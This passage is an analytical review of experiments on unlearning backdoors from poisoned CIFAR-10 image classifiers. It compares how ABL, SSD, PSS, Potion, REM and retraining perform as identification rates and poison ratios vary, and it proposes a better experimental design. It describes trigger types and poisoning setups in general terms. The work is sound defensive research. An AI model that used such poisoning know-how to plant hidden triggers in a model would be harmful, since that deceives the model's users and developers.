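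In the fixed-size mix, the poison ratio also affects how hard it is for a detector to reach a given identification rate. At a 10% poison ratio, drawing 5,000 pictures at random gives a rate of about 10%, so a 20% rate is only twice as good as chance. At a 1% ratio, drawing 500 at random gives about 1%, so a 20% rate is twenty times as good as chance. At an 80% identification rate, the detector can flag 2.2% of the clean pictures at the higher poison ratio, but only 0.2% at the lower one.

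Real detectors don't flag a smaller share of clean samples just because poison is rare, so their precision falls as the poison ratio falls. *SCR* (2026) reports that its detector found at least 98% of the poison in every setting and flagged on average less than 2% of the clean samples. Suppose a detector performs exactly at these limits on CIFAR-10. At a 10% poison ratio, it flags 4,900 poisoned and 900 clean images, a precision of 84%. At a 1% ratio, it flags 490 poisoned and 990 clean images, and precision drops to 33%.

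The second of these sets contains almost three times as many images as were poisoned. A fixed-size mix can't imitate it, because a mix with 98% recall also has 98% precision. High recall with low precision is probably common when poison is rare. *SAGE* describes a detector that starts with a few hand-checked examples. It removed about 180 to 220 clean images when the clean examples covered the classes evenly, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when they didn't. The datasets had at most 500 poisoned images, so precision in the uneven case was at most 25%.

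A fixed share has the same problem in a different form. Li (2024) demonstrated this in *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* by flagging 10% of CIFAR-10 at each of five poison ratios. The attack in the table is ISSBA, whose invisible trigger differs from image to image. The precision figures are calculated from the published error rates.

| Poison ratio | Highest possible recall | Recall | Highest possible precision | Precision |
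|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 79.0% | 20% | 15.8% |
| 5% | 100% | 93.6% | 50% | 46.8% |
| 10% | 100% | 94.5% | 100% | 94.5% |
| 15% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |

Recall drops at the two highest poison ratios only because the set was too small; detection there was as good as it could be. At 2%, recall looks respectable, but 4,210 of the 5,000 flagged pictures were clean. Li instead flags every picture on which a small auxiliary network is more than 95% confident. The set then grows with the amount of poison, from about 3,800 pictures at the 2% ratio to about 12,200 at the 20% ratio. This is better for a defender, but a reader can't work out $K$ unless the paper includes it.

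The way the unlearning set is built changes the balance in ABL's removal objective between forgetting the trigger and remembering it. At a 10% poison ratio and a 20% identification rate, the push to forget is only a little over twice as strong as the push to remember in the fixed-size mix, but 12 times as strong in the pure subset. ABL's own 1% share gives a factor of 11 if all the isolated pictures are poisoned. ABL as published therefore has a much easier task with a recall of only 10% than it has in Aramandla's mix with a recall of 20%. This may explain why ABL can work with so little of the poison in the original paper but fail against Aramandla's patch attack at the 20% rate, although the two studies also differ in their attacks and training.

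### Why absolute counts matter

Aramandla found that ABL needed higher identification rates to work at a 1% poison ratio, although by the same calculation this ratio should be much easier. At a 20% identification rate, the factor in the fixed-size mix rises from about 2 at the higher ratio to 25 at 1%, because so little poison is left in the retained data. The explanation in the thesis is that there were too few poisoned samples to learn from. A 20% identification rate gives 1,000 of them at the higher ratio and only 100 at 1%.

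Another possible reason is that a method takes fewer training steps per epoch on a smaller unlearning set. Aramandla trained the victim models in batches of 128 pictures. If the unlearning used the same batch size, one epoch of gradient ascent took 40 steps on a set of 5,000 pictures and 4 on a set of 500. A comparison that gives every method 20 epochs would then allow 800 steps on the larger set and 80 on the smaller one. In one series of runs at the 1% ratio, ABL reached a similar ASR at a lower rate when it had more epochs, so too few steps may have contributed to the problem.

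The pure subset has this problem even at a single poison ratio, because $K$ shrinks along with recall. At a 10% ratio, lowering recall from 80% to 20% cuts the set from 4,000 pictures to 1,000, and an epoch from 32 steps to 8. A method that does worse at the lower recall may suffer from the missed poison, from having fewer examples of the trigger, or from less training. In *TraceGuard*, a study of filters for image-text data, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) address a related problem with controls that remove an equal number of samples, which separate the benefit of choosing the right samples from the effect of discarding more data.

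Percentages become almost meaningless for very small sets. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup poisoned 100, 500 or 1,000 pictures, so 10% recall meant 10, 50 or 100 known examples. They also gave each method a single poisoned picture, a recall of 1%, 0.2% or 0.1%. With that one picture, their own method recovered 68% of the accuracy on triggered images that retraining without any poison would give, compared with an average of 94% when it had 10% to 100% of the poison. Selective Synaptic Dampening did no better than leaving the model alone. A reader told only "0.1% recall" would probably not expect any method to work. "One example" makes the result easier to understand, because every poisoned picture in that attack has the same white pixels in the same corner.

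The number of missed samples matters for a similar reason. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues compare poisoned pictures with pictures that have random wrong labels. A wrongly labelled picture left in the retained data does little harm beyond that one picture. Poisoned pictures share a trigger, so a model can learn to associate the trigger with the wrong label from a few of them and apply that label to any other picture with the trigger. "100 missed" is therefore more informative than "0.2% of the retained data", which can seem negligible.

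### What a paper should print

A reader can reconstruct every figure above from a few facts, and most of them fit on one line:

- $N$, the size of the training set
- $M$, the number of poisoned samples, and whether any come from the target class
- $K$, the size of the unlearning set
- $T$, the number of poisoned samples in it, and how the experimenter chose them
- how the experimenter chose the $K-T$ clean samples
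- whether every removal method received the same draw

For one of Aramandla's settings, the line could begin "$N$ = 50,000, $M$ = 5,000, $K$ = 5,000, $T$ = 4,000". *SAGE* comes close to this standard for detectors: it reports the number of true poisons found and the total number of samples removed, alongside the number of poisons in each dataset. If $K$ or $T$ varies between runs, the paper should also give the range.

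The choice of clean samples can affect the outcome as much as their number, but Aramandla's description of the mix doesn't specify how they were chosen. Unlearning a random draw of 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures spreads the damage over all ten classes. If all 1,000 come from the target class, airplane, gradient ascent trains the model not to predict "airplane" even for pictures of airplanes. That could make the removal method look better than it is, because a model that never predicts "airplane" has an ASR of zero, and losing the whole class lowers clean accuracy by at most 10 points.

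A more realistic option is to choose the clean samples that a detector would flag by mistake. An experimenter can do this by scoring all the clean samples with a real detector and taking the $K-T$ most suspicious ones. In the image-text data that Li, Xiao and colleagues studied, harmless but unusual examples could also get extreme scores. Using a detector to choose the poisoned samples is also more realistic, because a random draw treats them all as equally easy to find, whereas ABL, for example, picks those with the lowest loss.

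Finally, each method should get the same samples, including the clean ones. Two separate random draws of 1,000 clean pictures from 45,000 would share only about 22 pictures, and two draws of 100 poisoned pictures from 500 would share about 20. With separate draws, one method may by chance get more helpful examples than another. To find out how much the draw matters, an experimenter can make several draws and run every method on each. Publishing the indices of the chosen samples takes little space and lets other researchers add a method to the comparison later.

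## Ranking methods on mixed sets: how the winner changes with the assumed rate

Aramandla compared four removal methods on the same unlearning sets, then repeated the comparison with sets that contained less and less real poison. The methods were remove and retrain, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), Poisoned Sample Sensitivity (PSS) and Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD). The thesis's appendix lists clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) for every combination of method, attack, poison ratio and identification rate, so a reader can rank the methods in each setting. The rankings, counts and averages below come from those tables.

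### Eight victims and four rates

All the victim models are ResNet-18 networks that Aramandla trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. In each case 1% or 10% of the training pictures carried a trigger and the label "airplane". There were four triggers:

- The blended trigger is an alternating pattern laid over the whole picture, so that each pixel is 20% pattern and 80% original.
- The checkerboard trigger works the same way with a different pattern.
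- The patch is a square of 8 by 8 pixels, also at 20% opacity.
- The frequency trigger is invisible to the eye. The attacker breaks the picture down into waves of different frequencies, strengthens a few of them, mainly in the colour channels, and turns the result back into a picture.

Two poison ratios and four triggers give eight victim models. Their ASRs ranged from 95.52% to 100% and their clean accuracies from 86.71% to 91.59%. Each method then treated each victim model at identification rates of 100%, 80%, 50% and 20%, with clean images making up the rest of the set. That makes 32 settings with four methods in each, or 128 treated models. The tables give one result per treated model, with no repeated runs.

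### One trigger at four rates

Each cell below shows clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent, for the blended trigger at a 10% poison ratio. The victim model had a clean accuracy of 91.53% and an ASR of 99.96%.

| Identification rate | ABL | SSD | PSS | Remove and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.70 / 0.70 | 90.88 / 0.43 | 91.40 / 0.23 | 83.02 / 1.24 |
| 80% | 53.80 / 0.40 | 90.93 / 1.73 | 91.07 / 97.55 | 90.44 / 83.02 |
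| 50% | 76.00 / 0.20 | 91.46 / 12.35 | 89.94 / 99.84 | 84.52 / 97.76 |
| 20% | 86.80 / 2.20 | 91.57 / 17.21 | 90.80 / 98.68 | 78.57 / 94.62 |

PSS has the lowest ASR at the 100% rate and the highest at 80%. Its lead at 100% is tiny, since its 0.23% is about 21 of the 9,000 triggered test pictures and SSD's 0.43% is about 39. Its last place at 80% is much more reliable, because PSS barely weakened the backdoor at that rate.

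ABL had the lowest ASR at the 80% rate but lost 38 points of clean accuracy. SSD left an ASR of 1.73% and lost less than one point of accuracy, so almost any developer would prefer it. Chen and colleagues judge methods by accuracy minus ASR, which gives SSD 89.2 and ABL 53.4. Ranking by this measure instead of ASR alone changes the winner in seven of the 32 settings.

ABL's accuracy is lowest, at 53.80%, with 1,000 clean pictures in the unlearning set, and recovers to 86.80% with 4,000. This is also unexpected, because gradient ascent on more clean pictures should damage the model more. Aramandla observed that too many epochs of unlearning can lower ABL's accuracy, and the number of epochs varied between experiments. The 53.80% may therefore have more to do with when the run stopped than with the unlearning set.

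This result isn't a one-off, though. When Chen and colleagues ran ABL on a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, accuracy fell from 92.09% to 58.46% and the ASR fell to 0.22%. Li and colleagues, who invented ABL, got the opposite outcome with a smaller network. Accuracy stayed at 84.06%, almost the same as the victim model's, but the ASR was still 16.23%.

The 83.02% ASR for remove and retrain at the 80% rate looks like a misprint, because it matches the method's clean accuracy in the cell above. Its clean accuracy of 90.44% is also nearly five points higher than retraining reaches anywhere else in the thesis. If the true ASR were above 97.55%, PSS would be third on this trigger instead of last. This wouldn't change the overall result, since PSS is also last at the 80% rate on the other three triggers.

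### The winner in all 32 settings

The next table shows which method had the lowest ASR in each setting, and what that ASR was in per cent.

| Poison ratio | Trigger | 100% rate | 80% rate | 50% rate | 20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Blended | PSS 0.23 | ABL 0.40 | ABL 0.20 | ABL 2.20 |
| 10% | Checkerboard | ABL 6.10 | ABL 5.40 | ABL 0.01 | ABL 7.26 |
| 10% | Frequency | PSS 0.60 | ABL 4.01 | ABL 6.20 | ABL 96.40 |
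| 10% | Patch | ABL and PSS 1.00 | ABL 1.00 | ABL 2.00 | SSD 4.10 |
| 1% | Blended | SSD 0.64 | SSD 2.27 | SSD 4.42 | SSD 7.75 |
| 1% | Checkerboard | SSD 1.55 | SSD 1.89 | SSD 4.36 | SSD 4.77 |
| 1% | Frequency | SSD 12.22 | Retraining 26.04 | Retraining 61.71 | SSD 77.41 |
| 1% | Patch | ABL 2.90 | SSD 61.08 | ABL 89.30 | PSS 95.60 |

At the 10% poison ratio, ABL wins 12 of the 16 settings outright. At 1%, SSD wins 11 and ABL only two. Testing a single poison ratio could therefore seem to support either method, depending on the ratio chosen. On the blended trigger at an 80% rate, ABL's ASR is 0.40% at the 10% poison ratio and 44.06% at 1%, while SSD's hardly changes (1.73% and 2.27%).

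In six settings, even the top-ranked method left an ASR above 60%, so no method worked. A table of ranks alone would not show this. For example, ABL ranked first on the frequency trigger at the 20% rate with an ASR of 96.40%, while the other three methods were above 99%.

The choice of trigger matters as much as the poison ratio. These are the ASRs of ABL and SSD at a 10% ratio and a 20% rate:

| Trigger | ABL | SSD |
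|---|---|---|
| Blended | 2.20% | 17.21% |
| Checkerboard | 7.26% | 100% |
| Frequency | 96.40% | 100% |
| Patch | 98.00% | 4.10% |

A researcher who tested only the checkerboard would conclude that SSD is useless with bad unlearning sets and ABL is excellent, while one who tested only the patch would conclude the reverse. The two rows are otherwise identical, with the same network, dataset, poison ratio and identification rate.

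When SSD fails, it usually leaves the model almost unchanged. On the frequency trigger at the 20% rate, the treated model had a clean accuracy of 89.33% and an ASR of 100%, compared with 89.32% and 99.95% for the victim model. We would expect this if hardly any parameters exceeded the dampening threshold.

In theory, rare poison should be easier for SSD to handle, because the parameters that serve the backdoor then stand out more from the rest. The checkerboard results fit this (at an 80% rate, the ASR is 26.64% at the 10% ratio and 1.89% at 1%), but the patch results show the opposite (3.50% at 10% and 61.08% at 1%). The tables can't show whether the theory is right, since Aramandla had to tune SSD separately for each configuration. This tuning also means that SSD's good results may overstate how well it would work in practice. In *Potion*, Schoepf and colleagues point out that a defender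 who knows only part of the poison can check only approximately whether it is gone, so a real defender would have trouble finding the right settings.

With perfect identification at the 10% poison ratio, all four methods look good, and none of the 16 results has an ASR above 17.75%. *MUBox*, which used the same architecture and dataset with 5,000 poisoned pictures, all identified, also found that most of its methods removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high, with five exceptions. Testing with perfect identification is useful for checking that an implementation works. It is little help in choosing a method at this ratio, because the large differences appear only at identification rates of 80% and below. At the 1% ratio, a large difference appears even with perfect identification. On the frequency trigger, PSS left an ASR of 64.45%, while the other three methods left between 12.22% and 15.13%.

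### Averages over attacks

The thesis's main charts average the results over the four triggers. At the 10% poison ratio, the average ASRs are:

| Method | 100% rate | 80% rate | 50% rate | 20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 51.0% |
| SSD | 8.9% | 13.2% | 54.1% | 55.3% |
| PSS | 2.8% | 97.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Remove and retrain | 6.8% | 71.6% | 93.7% | 97.2% |

At the 20% rate, ABL and SSD each remove about half of the backdoor on average, but none of the eight results behind those two averages lies between 18% and 96%. Each method worked reasonably well on some triggers and failed completely on others, and the two methods failed on different triggers. Averaging accuracy also hides differences between models. ABL's mean accuracy at the 80% rate is 81%, but three models had about 90% and the fourth had 53.80%.

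Aramandla also concludes that methods relying on accurate identification were generally more effective than those that don't use identified samples. The averages support this only weakly. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which used 1,000 clean pictures and no poisoned ones, averaged 6.5% at this poison ratio, lower than every method in the table except ABL at an 80% rate.

Counting successes is more informative than averaging. Here, a method succeeds on a trigger if it leaves an ASR below 10% and a clean accuracy no more than 5 points below the victim model's. The table shows how many of the four triggers each method succeeded on.

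| Poison ratio | Method | 100% rate | 80% rate | 50% rate | 20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ABL | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | SSD | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | PSS | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | Remove and retrain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | ABL | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | SSD | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1% | PSS | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | Remove and retrain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two limits are arbitrary, and some results miss them narrowly. Remove and retrain did badly even with perfect identification, mostly because the retrained models' accuracy was 4 to 9 points below that of the victim models. The retrained models were probably trained for far fewer than 200 epochs.

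ABL's two successes at the 50% rate were on the frequency and patch triggers. At 20%, they were on the blended and checkerboard triggers, where it had ruined the model's accuracy at 50%. A worse unlearning set seems unlikely to cause this change by itself. Differences in tuning or stopping seem a more likely cause, and they make ABL's exact rank at any single rate less trustworthy.

### Does ABL tolerate inaccurate sets?

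According to the thesis's abstract, ABL can work well "even with small, inaccurate unlearning sample sets". It does tolerate inaccuracy when the set is large. With 5,000 pictures in the set, ABL's ASR was at most 6.20% on every trigger at the 80% and 50% rates, although two of the models lost a lot of accuracy and another lost some. At the 20% rate, it worked on two of the four triggers.

ABL also works with small sets if they are accurate. At the 1% poison ratio and a 100% identification rate, it left ASRs between 0.80% and 12.90%. When the set was both small and inaccurate, ABL failed every time, with a lowest ASR of 35.60% at the 80% rate and 82.25% at the 20% rate. The abstract recommends ABL for this combination, the only one in which it never worked. The main text qualifies this by saying that ABL needs higher identification rates at the 1% ratio.

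Aramandla's explanation, that there were too few poisoned samples to learn from, doesn't fit the size of the jump in ASR. On the patch trigger, lowering the identification rate from 100% to 80% only reduced the poisoned pictures in the set from 500 to 400, but the ASR rose from 2.90% to 87.20%. A small number of examples can also be enough, since SSD cut the ASR to 7.75% on the blended trigger and 4.77% on the checkerboard with just 100 poisoned pictures among 400 clean ones.

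Missed poison is not an obvious cause either, since it made up only 0.2% of the retained data at the 80% rate. The remaining possible causes are the 100 clean pictures in the unlearning set, or a training schedule that was too short for them. The short schedule is plausible, since extra epochs helped ABL in one series of runs in the thesis.

These failures may be compatible with Li and colleagues' report that ABL works at a 1% poison ratio. Using ABL's own isolation step, they measured ASRs from 0% to 13.36% over six attacks, which is close to the range in the thesis at a 100% identification rate. In a separate test at a 10% poison ratio, every picture the step isolated under the BadNets attack was poisoned. If isolation was nearly as accurate at 1%, the two studies agree, and ABL's original results at low poison ratios depended on a very good detector.

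With the patch trigger at a 10% ratio and a 20% rate, the ABL-treated model had an ASR of 98.00%, slightly above the victim's 96.38%, and its clean accuracy rose from 86.71% to 91.00%. These are the effects expected from ordinary extra training on partly poisoned data. The thesis's version of ABL fine-tunes the model on a "clean dataset" before unlearning, but the thesis doesn't state where that dataset comes from. If it was the retained data, 8.9% of it carried the trigger.

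### Why PSS collapsed

PSS failed as soon as the identification rate dropped from 100% to 80%. At the 10% poison ratio, its ASRs rose from between 0.23% and 9.53% to between 92.46% and 100%, and they hardly changed at lower rates. Aramandla attributes the failure to clean samples wrongly identified as poisoned, and concludes that even a few of them are harmful.

The experiment can't show this, because the unlearning set had a fixed size. Each clean sample in it took the place of a poisoned one, which stayed in the retained data. Any damage could come from unlearning clean samples, from missing poisoned ones, or from both.

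Other results suggest that missed poison is at least as likely to be the cause. Deleting 1,000 clean pictures does little harm to remove and retrain, so its failures at the 80% rate must come mainly from the 1,000 poisoned pictures left in the data. PSS would suffer in the same way if its relearning step trained on the retained data, but the thesis states only that relearning uses "clean samples".

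The treated models' behavior fits this explanation. Their clean accuracy was within 2.3 points of the victim models' at every rate below 100%, and at the 10% poison ratio their ASRs were within 4 points. After 20 epochs of unlearning and relearning, the models behaved much as they had before, which is what we would expect if each round of relearning restored the backdoor that unlearning had just weakened.

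Chen and colleagues missed at least 44% of the poison in most of their attacks but still reduced the ASR below 1% in all seven attacks on CIFAR-10. They relearned only on the 20% of pictures they judged most likely to be clean. So PSS can tolerate a lot of missed poison, provided that the poison stays out of the relearning data. This result doesn't rule out the possibility that the clean samples also weaken the unlearning step.

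The claim about "a few" clean samples also goes beyond the data. The smallest error Aramandla tested was one picture in five, and PSS had already failed at that rate. Three of the four rates therefore gave nearly the same result, and none fell between 80% and 100%, where the decline happens. Testing 99%, 95% and 90% would have shown whether PSS declines gradually or abruptly. Schoepf and colleagues tested ten rates in *Redirection for Erasing Memory*, which gives a better idea of such a curve.

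### What retraining reveals about the other results

Remove and retrain was unlikely to work at the 10% poison ratio. At an 80% identification rate, 2.2% of its training data were still poisoned, and in the thesis's victim models, 1% was enough for an ASR of at least 95.52%. Its failure there follows from the size of the attack, so it isn't evidence about how well a clever removal method would use the same samples.

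The retraining results also show roughly how many missed pictures each trigger needs. The table gives the ASR after retraining, in per cent. An asterisk marks the suspected misprint.

| Trigger | 1% ratio: none missed | 100 missed | 250 missed | 400 missed | 10% ratio: none missed | 1,000 missed | 2,500 missed | 4,000 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 11.95 | 10.46 | 73.55 | 80.90 | 1.24 | 83.02* | 97.76 | 94.62 |
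| Checkerboard | 11.30 | 99.17 | 99.31 | 99.63 | 6.98 | 99.94 | 99.95 | 100 |
| Frequency | 15.13 | 26.04 | 61.71 | 85.94 | 16.89 | 65.50 | 99.03 | 99.94 |
| Patch | 8.40 | 66.73 | 95.40 | 98.67 | 2.12 | 38.12 | 78.12 | 94.18 |

A hundred missed pictures restore the checkerboard backdoor almost completely but have no visible effect with the blended trigger. An 80% identification rate is therefore a much harder test with some triggers than with others, even at the same poison ratio.

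The table also shows roughly how noisy the thesis's numbers are. When identification is perfect, retraining sees no poison at either ratio, so the two "none missed" columns should nearly agree. They differ by 10.7 points for the blended trigger and 6.3 for the patch. More poison should also make a backdoor stronger, but with the patch, the ASR was 98.67% after 400 missed pictures and only 38.12% after 1,000. Chance may be part of the reason, and so may the retraining procedure, which could start from a saved checkpoint and stop early once the ASR was low.

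Differences of a few points shouldn't decide a ranking in these tables. PSS ranks first at the 100% rate by margins well within the noise. Noise doesn't explain the big reversals, though. PSS collapses at the 80% rate with every trigger at the 10% ratio, and ABL's and SSD's opposite results on the checkerboard and the patch are more than 90 points apart.

### What the shared set made possible

An earlier comparison shows why all methods should receive the same samples. Li and colleagues tested ABL against ten other ways of using the pictures it isolates, such as shuffling their labels or fine-tuning on the rest of the data. With 1% of the data isolated, all ten alternatives left an ASR above 99.9%, so the researchers also tested them with 20% isolated. Retraining from scratch then lowered the ASR to 11.21%, relabelling the pictures with a newly trained model lowered it to 21.26%, and shuffling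 their labels lowered it to 30.23%.

ABL's entry is 3.04% ASR and 86.11% accuracy in both tables. The same paper found that isolating more data lowers ABL's ASR and harms its accuracy, so a set twenty times as large is very unlikely to have given identical results. ABL's entry in the 20% table almost certainly comes from the 1% run. If so, the other methods in that table used a different unlearning set, and the table doesn't show how much accuracy ABL would have lost with the larger set.

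Aramandla avoided this problem by giving every method the same fixed set of samples. The thesis also varied the identification rate, the poison ratio and the trigger, and reported failures as well as successes. Its tables most clearly support its most general conclusion, that no method is best in all scenarios. If the thesis had tested only the 10% poison ratio and the 80% identification rate, ABL would have had the lowest ASR on all four triggers, and readers could not have known that it fails on all four at a 1% poison ratio.

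## Separating missed poison from false alarms

Missed poison and false alarms rise together in Aramandla's unlearning sets, so the results can't show which of them made PSS collapse at the 80% rate. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to vary recall and precision one at a time.

### A design with nine unlearning sets

The table gives a small design for CIFAR-10 with $M$ = 500 (a poison ratio of 1%). Each cell shows the size of the unlearning set, then the numbers of poisoned and clean images in it.

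| | Precision 100% | Precision 80% | Precision 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 100% (0 missed) | 500 (500 + 0) | 625 (500 + 125) | 2,500 (500 + 2,000) |
| Recall 80% (100 missed) | 400 (400 + 0) | 500 (400 + 100) | 2,000 (400 + 1,600) |
| Recall 20% (400 missed) | 100 (100 + 0) | 125 (100 + 25) | 500 (100 + 400) |

Moving along a row adds clean pictures while the number of missed poisoned pictures stays the same. Moving down the first column adds missed poisoned pictures with no false alarms. Aramandla's design covers only the diagonal, where all three sets contain 500 pictures.

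The four cells at the top left would be enough to explain a failure like that of PSS. Suppose a method works with the perfect set but fails with 400 + 100. The two remaining cells show why:

- If it fails with 400 + 0 but works with 500 + 125, missed poison is the cause.
- If it works with 400 + 0 but fails with 500 + 125, false alarms are the cause.
- If it fails with both, either error is enough.
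- If it works with both, only the combination does harm.

All cells in a row should contain the same poisoned pictures, and each smaller set should be part of the larger ones. Otherwise, a difference between two cells could come from which pictures happened to be chosen.

A method that fails at 20% recall may do so because the 400 missed pictures are still in the retained data or because it has only 100 examples of the trigger. One extra run can separate these causes. The experimenter gives the method the same 100 examples but deletes the 400 missed pictures from the retained data. If the method now works, the missed pictures caused the failure. If it still fails, it needs more examples. A real defender couldn't run this test, because it requires knowing which pictures are poisoned.

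Lower precision also changes the amount of training. With equal epochs, the set of 500 + 2,000 gets five times as many steps as the set of 500 + 0, while with equal steps, the method trains on each poisoned picture in the larger set only a fifth as often. Epochs and steps can't both be held constant, so the cells at the ends of a row are worth running twice, once with equal epochs and once with equal steps.

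A tenth set, with 500 clean pictures and no poison, is a useful control. If a method lowers the ASR with this set, the drop can't come from information about the trigger. The method may be damaging the model, or the extra training may be weakening the backdoor.

The perfect set shows whether a method works when identification is free of errors. One of the failures in *MUBox* had a clean accuracy of 10% and an ASR of nearly 100%, the scores of a model that assigns every picture to the target class. If a method fails like this on the perfect set, its results in the other cells can't show the effect of detection errors.

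The precision levels are realistic for this amount of poison. With evenly chosen clean examples, the detector in *SAGE* had a precision of about 70% if it found nearly all of the 500 poisoned pictures. With uneven examples, its false alarms came close to the 2,000 in the top right cell. The uneven examples sometimes lowered recall as well, so the bottom right cell, where both precision and recall are low, is also worth testing.

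With four methods and three repetitions, the nine cells require 108 treated models for one trigger, fewer than the 128 in Aramandla's thesis.

### What happens as recall falls

Goel and colleagues tested the first column of this design in finer steps, giving each method 10% to 100% of the poisoned pictures in steps of 10%, with no clean ones mixed in. They ran every setting with three random seeds and measured corrected accuracy, the share of triggered test pictures that a model assigns to their true class. The table shows their results for a ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned pictures. The model's clean accuracy was 90.52% before treatment.

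| Method | Trains on the retained data | Corrected accuracy with less than 80% of the poison known | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and retrain | Yes | No improvement | +0.75 |
| Fine-tuning all layers | Yes | Poor | +0.97 |
| Scrub | Yes | Poor | +0.69 |
| Bad Teacher | Yes | Poor | +0.29 |
| SSD | No | Good, from 10% upwards | −8.94 |

Scrub alternates between training the model to diverge from its original outputs on the unlearning set and training it on the retained data. Bad Teacher trains the model to match an untrained network's outputs on the unlearning set and the victim model's outputs on everything else.

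Remove-and-retrain and fine-tuning on retained data use the unlearning set only to decide what to leave out, so a shortage of examples can't explain their failure. Each method also had the same number of training steps at every recall level. That leaves missed poison as the cause, which confirms the prediction for both methods. Even when 80% of the poison was known, the 100 missed pictures kept the backdoor working. The researchers found similar trends when they poisoned 100 or 1,000 pictures.

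SSD's results also matched its formula, in which the importance ratio of the backdoor's parameters is the same whether a pure unlearning set holds 50 pictures or 500. SSD removed the backdoor at every recall level, and its loss of clean accuracy hardly depended on recall. However, Goel and colleagues picked the best of 50 combinations of settings for each point, and SSD's success depended heavily on that choice.

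In *Redirection for Erasing Memory*, Schoepf and colleagues attribute losses like the 8.94 points on CIFAR-10 (3.25 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes) to the lack of a repair step. Models are usually repaired by training on the retained data, but if that data contains missed poison, the training also restores the backdoor. In Goel and colleagues' table, every method that preserved accuracy trained on the retained data, and none of them worked at low recall.

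Scrub is the method most similar to PSS in this comparison. It unlearned only during the first 200 of its 1,000 steps, then kept training on data that contained the missed poison. Its failure supports the view that PSS would relearn the trigger in the same way. But Scrub did much better on PCam, a set of medical images with two classes, even when little of the poison was known. Goel and colleagues had expected this, because with two classes a model that moves away from the wrong label can only move to the right one.

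Relearning may therefore explain less of Scrub's poor score on CIFAR-10 than it seems to. Scrub may have weakened the backdoor without restoring the right answers. If a model stops classifying a triggered cat as an airplane but classifies it as a frog instead, its ASR falls and its corrected accuracy stays the same. A researcher could check both explanations by measuring Scrub's ASR as well, and by repeating the test with the missed poisoned pictures deleted from the retained data.

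### Why label noise gives a different curve

Results on ordinary labelling mistakes don't carry over to backdoors. Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after changing 20%, 50% or 80% of the labels at random. They gave three unlearning methods between 25% and 100% of the mislabelled pictures. Accuracy rose steadily with the share provided, and even 25% brought a substantial gain. One of the three methods was plain fine-tuning on the retained data, which Goel and colleagues found nearly useless against a trigger.

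Unlike poisoned pictures, randomly mislabeled ones share no trigger, so finding half of them lets a method remove about half of the harm. Schoepf and colleagues tested retraining on three kinds of corruption: random wrong labels, labels swapped between two classes, and a trigger. The more regular the pattern, the more suddenly retraining failed as recall fell.

SSD tolerates missed samples when it removes backdoor triggers, but this tolerance does not extend to corrupted data in general. In Goel and colleagues' test with swapped labels, SSD failed at every recall level, while retraining improved steadily as more of the swapped pictures became known.

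### Methods designed for missed poison

Potion, by Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, is a version of SSD for defenders who know only part of the poison. SSD estimates a parameter's importance by averaging squared gradients, so in a set of 100 pictures, one with ten times the usual gradient would contribute about as much as the other 99 together. SSD could then shrink parameters that matter mainly for that picture. Potion uses an estimate that is less sensitive to such outliers. It also chooses its settings automatically, shrinking more and more parameters until the model's accuracy on the unlearning set falls below a threshold.

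Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup tested Potion on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 0.2%, 1% and 2% of the training data poisoned. On average, Potion healed 93.72% of the poison, SSD 83.41% and retraining on the retained data 40.68%. A score of 100% means the treated model classifies triggered pictures as well as a model retrained without any poison. Retraining's average includes runs where all the poison is known, in which it should score close to 100%, so its average when only some of the poison is known must be lower than 40.68%.

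These results again fit the prediction that missed poison does little harm to SSD and its relatives. That prediction has a limit, because SSD failed when only one poisoned picture was known, while Potion still did fairly well. One picture is a poor basis for estimating an average, although SSD's formula doesn't adjust for the number of samples in the average. The ten-point gap between Potion and SSD could come from the new importance estimate or from the search for settings, and the averaged results don't show which.

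Potion does badly on less regular corruption. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory*, Schoepf and colleagues multiplied accuracy on corrupted inputs by accuracy on clean ones, then averaged the result over three kinds of corruption and ten recall levels. Potion scored 36.16, retraining 48.52 and the untreated model 31.72. Potion's average accuracy on clean test images was only 53.06%. Random wrong labels leave traces throughout a network, so Potion had to dampen far more of it.

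Gradient ascent on the unlearning set alone scored 55.50 in the same test, higher than retraining. It did better on the trigger than on irregular mistakes. This indirectly supports the prediction that ABL, which also uses ascent, can tolerate missed poison as long as its unlearning set is pure.

The method that Schoepf and colleagues propose, REM, repairs the model on contaminated data but tries to control where the network stores the backdoor. It works in four steps:

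1. REM adds new, untrained neurons to the network.
2. It unlearns the known poisoned samples from the original neurons, without using the retained data.
3. It trains the enlarged network on all the training data. Every known poisoned sample passes through the same group of new neurons, so the backdoor should form there. Further unlearning keeps it out of the original neurons.
4. It deletes the new neurons.

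With half of the poison known, the original part of the network at first gave the attacker's label to 99% of the poisoned pictures. After five epochs, this fell to about 10%, the level of chance. REM's overall score was 73.40, the highest in the test. A method that trains on missed poison can therefore still remove the backdoor, even though ordinary retraining fails under the same condition.

Reload, a method from Newatia and colleagues, takes one gradient ascent step, resets the weights most closely tied to the samples to be forgotten, and then fine-tunes on the retained data until convergence. They report that it works with only 10% of the corrupted data identified. This is surprising because the last step trains on everything the search missed, which by the argument for retraining should bring the trigger back. Running Reload with 100 known poisoned pictures, once with the 400 missed ones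 in the retained data and once without them, would show whether resetting a few weights can prevent this.

### What happens as precision falls

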